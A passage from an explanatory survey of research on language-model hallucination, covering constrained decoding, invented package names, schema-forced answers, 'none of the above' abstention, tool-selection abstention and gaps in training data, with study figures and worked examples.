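1. The software looks up the tokens that can come next. At the start, these are "Austr" and "Nor".
2. The model computes its usual probabilities, for example 50% for "The", 30% for "Austr", 10% for "Nor" and 10% for everything else.
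3. The mask sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, which leaves 30% and 10%.
4. Renormalization divides these by their sum of 40%, giving 75% for "Austr" and 25% for "Nor".
5. The decoder picks a token. If it picks "Austr", only "ia" and "alia" can follow.

The end-of-sequence token becomes available only once a name is complete. No step checks whether the chosen country answers the question.

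The guarantee covers only finished outputs. In *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), only 88.4% of one small model's masked outputs on a set of math problems could be read as valid records, probably because the others hit the token limit.

### Names that exist and names that do not

Entity linking matches a mention in a text to an entry in a reference work, such as deciding which Wikipedia article "Jordan" refers to. The system in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) does this by generating the article's title. *GenIE* (2021) points out that unconstrained generation doesn't always produce the name of a real entry. The 2020 system prevents this by storing about six million Wikipedia titles in a prefix tree and blocking any token that wouldn't continue one of them.

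As *Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (2021) explains, the system scores a title by its probability. Scoring all six million titles would be too slow, so it uses beam search, which keeps only the best partial titles at each step, typically about ten. Titles average six tokens, so the search is short, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of titles. The tree guarantees that the chosen article exists, but the model can still pick the article on Michael Jordan when the text is about the country Jordan.

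Invented software packages are a more dangerous case. Packages are code that programmers download from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The five newer models had 104 invented names in common. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can register such a name, upload malware under it and wait for programmers to install it.

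A mask that permits only registered package names would reduce the rate of invented names to zero for any model. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested seven other defenses on eight small open models. One defense, which gave the model package information retrieved from the registry, lowered the rate in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. When the prompts contained made-up package names, 81–95% of the Ruby packages the models recommended did not exist. A registry mask would have blocked all of these names, but it would not have identified the package to use instead.

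A mask blocks correct names that are missing from its list. Python's built-in modules, such as "math" and "json", are not in the registry, and Djire and colleagues found that earlier studies had wrongly counted such modules as invented. This inflated the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. The same list used as a mask would have blocked correct code. Churilov found a similar problem with packages whose name in code differs from their name in the registry, such as PyYAML, which programmers import as "yaml". Lists also go out of date. Churilov's corrected rates are about a fifth lower than his earlier ones, partly because the old lists lacked packages that were registered later.

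Existing packages can also be harmful or unsuitable. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data were registered within six months, one of them with malware. An up-to-date mask would then permit these names. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed.

### Well-formed outputs with wrong contents

The same limit applies to data records and function calls, which are structured instructions for other software. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave 14 such tasks to five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without a mask, one model followed the schema on every task and the other four on 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks. With a mask, all five did on every task.

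The mask also removed some errors in content. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct. But in another task, which required both a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, with or without the mask. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. This task accounts for the whole gap between the model's average masked score of 94.3% and a perfect score. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

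Chavan's tasks were few and handmade, but larger tests show the same pattern. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) studies text models that start with a row of blanks and fill in several at once. Masking each position separately doesn't work for these models. For a two-character number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, but choosing the positions independently can produce "..". Dang and Ermon's method works out which combinations of tokens are valid and samples from those, so every output satisfies the constraint. The table shows their results for Dream-7B when it chooses the most probable tokens.

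| Task | What the constraint enforces | Well-formed without it | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (real user requests) | The schemas of the available functions | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Database queries | Query grammar, existing tables and columns | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | The grid and the given digits | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | Correct sums that end at the target | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |

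In the arithmetic task, every well-formed output is a correct solution, so the constraint removes all errors. For database queries, limiting the model to real tables and columns turned more than a quarter of the outputs from malformed to well-formed, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. In function calling, all the constrained calls fit the schemas, but 28.5% were wrong. Without the constraint, 22.8% of calls were well-formed but wrong, so some malformed calls had become wrong ones that software would accept. A second model, LLaDA-8B, got 65.6% of the calls right with the constraint.

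*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured this shift directly in three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using puzzles and short calculations. When the prompt only asked for the format, 61.5% of all outputs were valid, and 49.5% of all outputs were valid but wrong. A mask that allowed only a short answer field made every output valid, but 88.9% were wrong.

In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without the mask, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when Ray applied the mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry, which the schema allowed because it accepted any positive whole number of minutes.

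### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking can also change which of the valid outputs a model tends to produce. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The only permitted strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The model picks every digit at random, so without a mask each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32.

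One way to enforce the rule is to let the model write complete strings and discard the invalid ones. Each of the 17 valid strings then has a probability of 1/17. Masking permits both digits at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time. It then has to continue with zeros, because no other valid string starts with 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

| Output | No mask | Discard and retry | Mask |
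|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 3.1% | 5.9% | 50% |
| Each string starting with 1 | 3.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| All invalid strings together | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |

The mask replaces every invalid string with the same valid one. If the correct answer is 10110, the masked model is no more likely to give it than the unmasked one, but its errors are harder to spot. Similarly, if a model starts to write an invented package name, a prefix tree could force it to finish with a real name that begins the same way, even if that package is unrelated to the task.

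Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, describe the distortion in terms of feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens at a given step. In the example with three countries, it is 40% at the first step. If the feasible mass at step t is α_t, masking changes the probability of a permitted text from p to

p / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_n).

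For 00000, the feasible mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the probability rises from 1/32 to (1/32)/(1/16) = 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, the feasible mass is 1 at every step, so the probability doesn't change. The mask favors texts that pass through steps with low feasible mass, because at those steps it moves the forbidden tokens' probability to the allowed tokens.

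If every permitted output starts with the same bracket, forcing that bracket raises all their probabilities by the same factor and doesn't change their order. But the model may then have to continue a text that it would rarely have started. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and output a record with a single answer field. Without the constraint, it would probably have begun with an ordinary word. The permitted tokens had almost no probability at the start of the output, and the constrained model answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14.

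### Correcting the distortion

Discarding invalid outputs gives the right probabilities but can take many attempts. On average, the binary example needs about two attempts, while a format that the model follows once in a million times would need a million. ASAp, an earlier method, records which beginnings led to invalid outputs and makes them less likely in later attempts. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one database query with a full grammar.

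The ideal correction multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the chance that the unmasked model would then complete a valid output. In the binary example, this chance is 1/16 after a 0, while a valid output is certain after a 1. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability 1/17 instead of 1/2, which makes all 17 strings equally likely again.

Calculating these chances exactly is impractical for real grammars, so Özgü and colleagues trained a small program, SHIM, to estimate them from the proposed token and information the masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. On 12 of them, a simple version produced probabilities at least as close to the ideal ones as plain masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results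 on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking came closest to the ideal on one.

These methods restore the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs. If the model gives a false answer a higher probability than the true one, even a perfect correction leaves the false answer more likely. Özgü and colleagues measured the fit to the model's probabilities rather than the accuracy of the answers, so their results don't show that SHIM reduces hallucination.

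### Whether a format lowers accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula to argue that masking does no harm in itself. Feasible mass is never above 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability of a permitted text. A correct answer that the mask permits is therefore at least as likely with the mask as without it, if the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same.

This makes Ray's calendar result puzzling. Masked accuracy would have been at least 91.5% if the mask had permitted the correct entries exactly as the model wrote them without it. The mask may, for example, have required one order of fields or one style of spacing while the validity check accepted several. Ray also found that the masked accuracy of another model, SmolLM2, depended on which software applied the mask.

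Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how studies score answers that are correct but badly formatted. Reddy and colleagues tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 500 competition math problems. When they ignored formatting, the largest model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the required format, and 47.6% when a mask also enforced that format. When an answer also had to be in the exact format, prompting alone scored 47.0%, almost the same as masking. Many of the correct answers that masking seemed to remove were therefore in a form that software could not have used.

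Ray's puzzles and calculations show the same pattern. Masking lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0% when correct answers got credit despite bad formatting, but only from 12.0% to 11.0% when they did not. SmolLM2 became more accurate with the mask because it had often failed to follow the format on its own.

The schema also matters, because small models often need to write out their reasoning before they answer. Reddy and colleagues' example schema has only an answer field. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) included a reasoning field in its formats and found a much smaller effect from masking. Across six open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, while the mask accounted for 1.6 points.

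Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on math problems when a mask forced it to use XML, a format with labeled tags. It often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with XML, and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy with JSON, the most common format for such records. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 nano's training had focused on JSON.

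Letting the model reason freely and applying the mask afterward recovers most of the lost accuracy. Reddy and colleagues first have the model write an unrestricted draft, then generate the formatted answer with the draft in view. The draft makes the required text more likely, which raises feasible mass. It also contains the worked solution, so unlike the corrections to the probabilities, it can lead to a better answer. The 1-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school math problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%, and the largest model's score on the competition problems rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-step procedure, which requires a second call to the model, in 72 comparisons. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 and lowered it in two.

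### Constraints that carry information about the answer

A schema can also include what is known about the answer, such as its type, length or range, as Nguyen and colleagues showed. One of their tasks is to join the last letters of four names, so the answer must have exactly four letters. Llama3-8B reasoned freely first, and any mask applied only to its answer. It got 53.6% right both with no mask and with a mask that enforced only the format. Requiring four letters raised this to 71.0%.

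In one case, a model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". The length rule made it add a letter, and it wrote "oyaa". The rule helped because the reasoning already contained the answer. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, so they gain less. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 94.7% to 95.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a fixed list of two answers by asking four models whether film reviews were positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models, at 81.6%, 92.6% and 89.6%, and raised the fourth from 94.6% to 94.8%. The models had already been following the instruction, so the restriction had almost nothing to remove and nearly all the errors remained.

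A list can even steer a model toward an unhelpful answer. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose its own failed attempts at 100 difficult questions. A mask forced it to choose one of five causes, such as finding the wrong passage or making a faulty inference. It chose "formatting mismatch" in 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, and often then corrected the format but left the underlying error in place. It eventually answered 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% when it could describe its mistakes freely, though this difference could be due to chance.

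Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee also requires the permitted outputs to include the correct answer. If a list omits it, the model cannot answer correctly, and unless the list includes a way to decline, every permitted output is wrong.

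## Fixed answer lists and the option to decline

If a fixed list lacks the right answer for a share m of inputs and the model has to choose anyway, the error rate is at least m. If the model chooses correctly on a share a of the other inputs, then

error rate = m + (1 − m) × (1 − a).

A better model raises a, but it can't reduce m. That takes a change to the list or to the inputs.

### A form with no "unknown"

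Suppose a model fills in a form for each of 1,000 customer calls. One required field records the customer's mood as "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated", and 80 of the calls have no transcript. The model must still enter a mood for those 80. Some entries may be true by luck, but none has any support in the record, so all 80 count as hallucinations. The error rate is therefore at least 8%, even if the model is right about every other call. If it is right about 95% of the other 920, it makes another 46 errors, and the rate rises to 12.6%.

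Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, ran a similar test with 20 support tickets whose calls had no transcript. When GPT-5.5 could answer in prose, it never invented the customer's mood. When a form required one, it entered a mood on all 20 tickets, inferring frustration from details such as high priority and three earlier contacts. The form also required a quote from the customer. GPT-5.5 wrote in that text field that no quote was available, but the fixed list of moods left no room for such a disclaimer.

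In a larger experiment, Usman showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, then asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers and in 100% of forms with required fields. When every field offered an "insufficient evidence" value or could stay empty, the rate was 0%.

That remedy worked much less well for the nine open-weight models, which still invented reactions in 60–100% of such forms. They also invented reactions in 65–100% of their prose answers, so the form explains little of their error. Usman then tested five of them with a mask that permitted the "insufficient evidence" value. In about 200 outputs, these five never used that value for the public's mood and never left the main themes or the typical reaction empty.

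Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose all 40 times instead of filling in the required form, so it invented nothing on the form. These replies were honest, but they would have broken any software that needed a completed form, and a mask would have made them impossible.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, warns that forcing a model to follow a schema can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI's software requires every field to be present, but developers can let a field hold an empty value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instead includes a prompt that tells models to enter the first value on the list if they can't extract a required field and the schema has no default. Later readers of the record can't tell that placeholder from a value the model extracted.

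### Removing the right option

Multiple-choice tests have shown that models decline to choose a listed answer too rarely. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with four options per question. They replaced the last option with "none of the above", so it was correct only when the option it replaced had been correct. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for that option became much less calibrated. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose it too rarely, and showing the model 20 example questions didn't help.

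Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question just by comparing the options with one another. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge separately whether each option is correct.

Some of those errors could come from questions the model couldn't have answered anyway. To exclude such questions, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, kept only those that a model got right in every order of the options. When they replaced the right option with "none of the above", accuracy on the MMLU questions ranged from 17.2% for LLaMA 2 13B to 60.3% for GPT-4o. They suggest that models pick the least incorrect option without ruling out the others. When LLaMA 3 70B judged the options one at a time, it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones but rejected only 41.7% of the incorrect ones.

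Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU and found that scores typically fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the right answer. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal, so the option's presence alone did not cause the drop.

The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a math problem and check whether it is listed, but it can't do this for most ethics questions.

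Removing the right option can also make another option defensible. In one of Tam and colleagues' examples, the right answer is "a fetus", but without it "an embryo" becomes defensible. They used GPT-4o to exclude such questions, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample. Some of the measured errors may therefore be defensible answers to questions that should have been excluded.

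### Penalties for a wrong choice

Newer models do better, at least in mathematics. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option math questions, after filtering out cases where another option might also be correct. They told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. The stated scoring gave 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong choice.

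The main results cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in every run of the original test. The table shows how often each model then chose a wrong option instead of abstaining.

| Model | Wrong choices after removal of the right option |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27.6% |
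| GPT-4.1 nano | 45.5% |

Qwen3-8B's low figure is less reliable than the others, because about 23% of its responses on the altered questions were unusable.

With this scoring, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above 20%, so the penalty discourages only guesses that are quite unlikely to be right. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made almost no difference, while the wording of the instruction mattered far more. When Kim and Jung stated the penalty without mentioning that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate of wrong choices rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. A developer who doesn't know that a list is incomplete may not think to include that warning.

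They also tested two of the models on 340 questions from a range of subjects. GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen3-8B on 32.7%. The gap between the two tests fits Tam and colleagues' finding that mathematics is the easier case, though the tests differ in more than subject.

### Models that can only choose from a list

Decision models are an extreme case of a bounded output space. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), they return a probability for each option instead of generating text, and they often overstate the probability of their most likely answer. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three of them (Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions) lists with no right choice, then added "none of the above" as the only correct answer. Munot uses "confidence" to mean the highest probability on the list.

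| Choices on the list | Mean confidence without "none of the above" | "None of the above" chosen when available |
|---|---|---|
| Random software tools | 0.74–0.79 | 93–98% |
| Random text passages | 0.49–0.71 | 100% |
| Related passages that don't support an answer | 0.61–0.67 | 79–88% |
| Human rights articles that a case doesn't violate | 0.83–0.87 | 7–37% |

The probabilities have to sum to one, so some option always ranks highest. But the legal lists had ten choices, and a model with no preference would have given each 0.10. A developer who accepted any answer above 0.8 would have accepted many of these answers. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models that answer questions about videos. Removing the right option hardly lowered their confidence, and "none of the above" received almost no probability.

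The last two rows of the table differ in what the model has to work out. In one, the model reads a passage on a neighboring topic, which often plainly lacks the needed fact. In the other, a legal task, it reads the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and selects the articles that were violated. To choose "none of the above" correctly, it has to conclude that there was no violation, which amounts to deciding the case. The models were most confident on the legal lists and chose "none of the above" least often there.

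The mean confidence that Munot reports covers only the lists a model answered, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 46% of the lists of random choices, counting those with and without "none of the above" together. Also, "none of the above" was correct whenever it was available, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures how often a model fails to abstain when it should, but not how often it abstains when a listed answer is correct.

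### What a decline option costs

*ExtractBench* (2026), a test of filling in records from documents, counts a value in a field that should be empty as a hallucination, and a missing value that the source contains as an omission. Letting a model decline reduces hallucinations but causes some omissions, so it is worthwhile only if the model declines mainly when it should.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have no right answer on the list. A model that declines 90% of these and 10% of the others declines correctly 90 times and unnecessarily 90 times. That is a good result if it would otherwise have given 100 false answers. But if it declined at random, it would answer fewer questions with the same share of errors among its answers.

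Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured both false answers and unnecessary abstentions in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. For each group of five questions about a text, they removed two of the right answers from the options. In one version, the five questions shared a single list of options, and the instructions allowed the model to answer "none". In the other, each question had its own list with "none of these" printed on it. Qwen3-32B gave false answers to 99.3% of the unanswerable questions in the shared version and 52.2% in the separate one, while its unnecessary abstentions rose from zero to 10.9%. With the printed option, all eleven models gave fewer false answers, and ten abstained unnecessarily more often. The two versions also differ in layout, so the printed option may not account for the whole change.

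Training can shift this balance too. Tam and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on pairs of right and wrong responses to questions that included "none of the above". Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. At these rates, the training raises overall accuracy only if the right answer is missing from the options in more than about 24% of questions.

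Models can also choose a spare option for the wrong reason. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Average accuracy across three models fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" had a similar effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

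Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, and Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered the first time. But guessing would have given 50%, so many of the abstentions may have reflected uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

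### Declining to call a tool

An AI agent often has to choose from a list of software tools, or use none if none is suitable. A mask that permits only the tools' names would force it to call one every time. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested a fairer mask that also permits "None" on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In both English and Korean, each of 200 requests appeared once with a suitable tool among the ten offered and once without one.

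A mask that allows only a name also cuts off any explanation, so Lee separated the two effects. The models answered freely, with a forced stop after the first line, and with both the stop and the mask. Compared with free answers, the stop and mask together significantly reduced correct abstentions in four of the six model-language pairs and significantly increased them in none. They improved the choice of tool in all six.

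The largest loss was for the smallest model when tested in English. Its correct abstentions fell by 29.5 points, while its correct tool choices rose by 17 points. For this model, the combination lowers overall accuracy if more than about 37% of requests have no suitable tool. The models abstained less often even though "None" was still available.

In Korean, the stop lowered the same model's abstention accuracy by 20 points, and the mask restored 19.5. This recovery came mostly from making answers readable, rather than from better decisions. Across the experiment, the mask turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of those responses had contained no readable answer. Lee tested only small models, and the prompts without a suitable tool included two examples answered "None", which probably raised abstention in all three conditions.

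### A gate outside the model

If a model can't tell when to decline, separate software could decide for it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, proposes a gate that blocks an answer when its support looks weak. The gate calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3.

A is the share of three attempts that agree, P is how closely the answer matches the answer to a rephrased question, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks any answer with S above 0.55. A composite version also instructs the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and withholds the answer if the model abstains or the gate blocks it.

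Hintsanen tested three older models on 50 questions, ten of each of five types. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Hallucinations, all 50 questions | Hallucinations, conflicting sources | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| Instruction only | 0% | 0% | 1 of 10 |
| Gate only | 20% | 70% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 1 of 10 |

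The gate failed when two supplied sources contradicted each other. The model picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, in words that appeared in the text, and measures of consistency and word overlap can't detect that another source disagrees. Even the lowest values reported for these answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a score of 0.54, just under the threshold for declining.

For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the composite did no better than the instruction alone and had the same problem of unnecessary refusal. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced hallucinations from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question.

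On 100 further questions with no supplied text, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate. But C is always zero without a text, so an answer can pass only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. Hintsanen also counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, so the gate earned its perfect score partly by blocking answers that may have been correct.

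## Gaps and faults in the training data

A list that contains the right answer helps only if the model can choose it, which depends largely on what the model learned in training. Some facts are too rare in the training text for a model to learn them reliably. Others appear in only one word order or compete with more common associations. Some of the text is also wrong or out of date.

### How a model learns facts

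Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and no attribute could be worked out from another. The tests used wordings the model hadn't seen for that person, so repeating a memorized sentence wasn't enough. Learning went through three phases:

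1. The model learned how common each value was, for example what share of people came from Shanghai.
2. Performance then stopped improving, at the level of a model that knows these shares but nothing about any individual. The more people the data contained, the longer this plateau lasted.
3. The model began to link names to attributes.

During the plateau, the attention layers were learning to carry information from the person's name to the position where the model predicts the attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

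Before the third phase, the model's probabilities for a person it had never seen matched the overall share of each attribute, which is the best it could do. In the third phase, it started linking names to attributes and also began to hallucinate, assigning specific attributes to unfamiliar names. It was less confident about unfamiliar people than about people in the training data, but still far too confident.

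A fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model learns it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted invented facts into the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over about the first 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites an experiment in which each exposure slightly raised the probability the model assigned to a fact, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again.

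The variety of training examples also affects how well a model learns a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on repeated statements of a fact. Many of the models' answers were only approximately right, so accuracy was 26–28 points lower under strict grading than under lenient. Training on varied examples gave better results on questions that required applying the fact.

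### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

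To test whether the number of relevant documents in the training data affected accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues deleted those documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on questions about popular subjects. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

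Newer models have learned many more rare facts but can't always recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse order. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

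Part of this gap comes from the stricter test for knowing a fact. But the tests were the same for rare and popular facts, and the two groups differed mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning before answering added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. The rare facts were still in Wikipedia, so the results are weak evidence about facts that appear only in an obituary or a local record.

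Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references were real, and another model judged their relevance. For 16 models of known size, the combined score from 0 to 1 roughly followed

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives a score of 0.35 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.57 on one with a million. The two factors explained about 60% of the variation in scores.

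DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32. This comparison is weak evidence, because each score is based on about ten references and a topic with 32 works has few real references to name. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works. Smith also co-founded the checking service, although Smith's co-authors validated it separately and found it never accepted a fabricated reference.

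Rarity can also lead a model to omit facts instead of stating falsehoods. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the share of GPT-5.4's statements that were correct fell only from 79% for the most popular subjects to 76% for the least popular, but the share of reference facts they covered fell from 39% to 24%. For DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy fell too, from 63% to 51%. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on rare facts with several correct answers. The three strongest models named at least one correct answer more than 97% of the time, but the best open-weight model named all of them on only about 52% of questions.

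Collecting more text of the same kind does little to help a model learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that five times as much data would usually bring only small gains. Facts that are rare in one web collection also tend to be rare in others. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), a larger dataset raised the hallucination rate because it contained more facts to learn, while training longer on a fixed dataset lowered the rate. To fix a particular gap, developers therefore need to repeat the missing fact in the training data, preferably in varied wording. Facts that never appear in the data remain a problem, as the singleton-rate theorem implies.

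### Facts learned in one direction

A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. Text that names the band before the club trains the model to predict the club from the band, but not the band from the club.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments, in which the failures came from word order rather than an inability to understand inverse relations. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was almost the same in both directions. More data can therefore close this gap if it contains the missing order.

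A fair test of the reversal curse needs a question whose answer follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two sides of "A is B" doesn't always produce a true statement. For example, every poodle is a dog, but not every dog is a poodle.

The reversal curse is now milder but still measurable. Twelve of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled fewer facts when asked about them in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning narrowed this gap from about 9 percentage points to 2.

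### Common associations that override rarer ones

A model can also give false answers when every statement in its training data is true. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen chat model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, because the link between Bengio and machine learning had overridden the word "African".

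To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements. The two prompts in a pair shared most of their tokens but had different correct endings, as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". One kind of statement appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other. The relative hallucination rate R is the rate at which the model gave the common ending to the rarer prompt, divided by the rate at which it gave that ending correctly. It followed

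R = α log(P/P₀),

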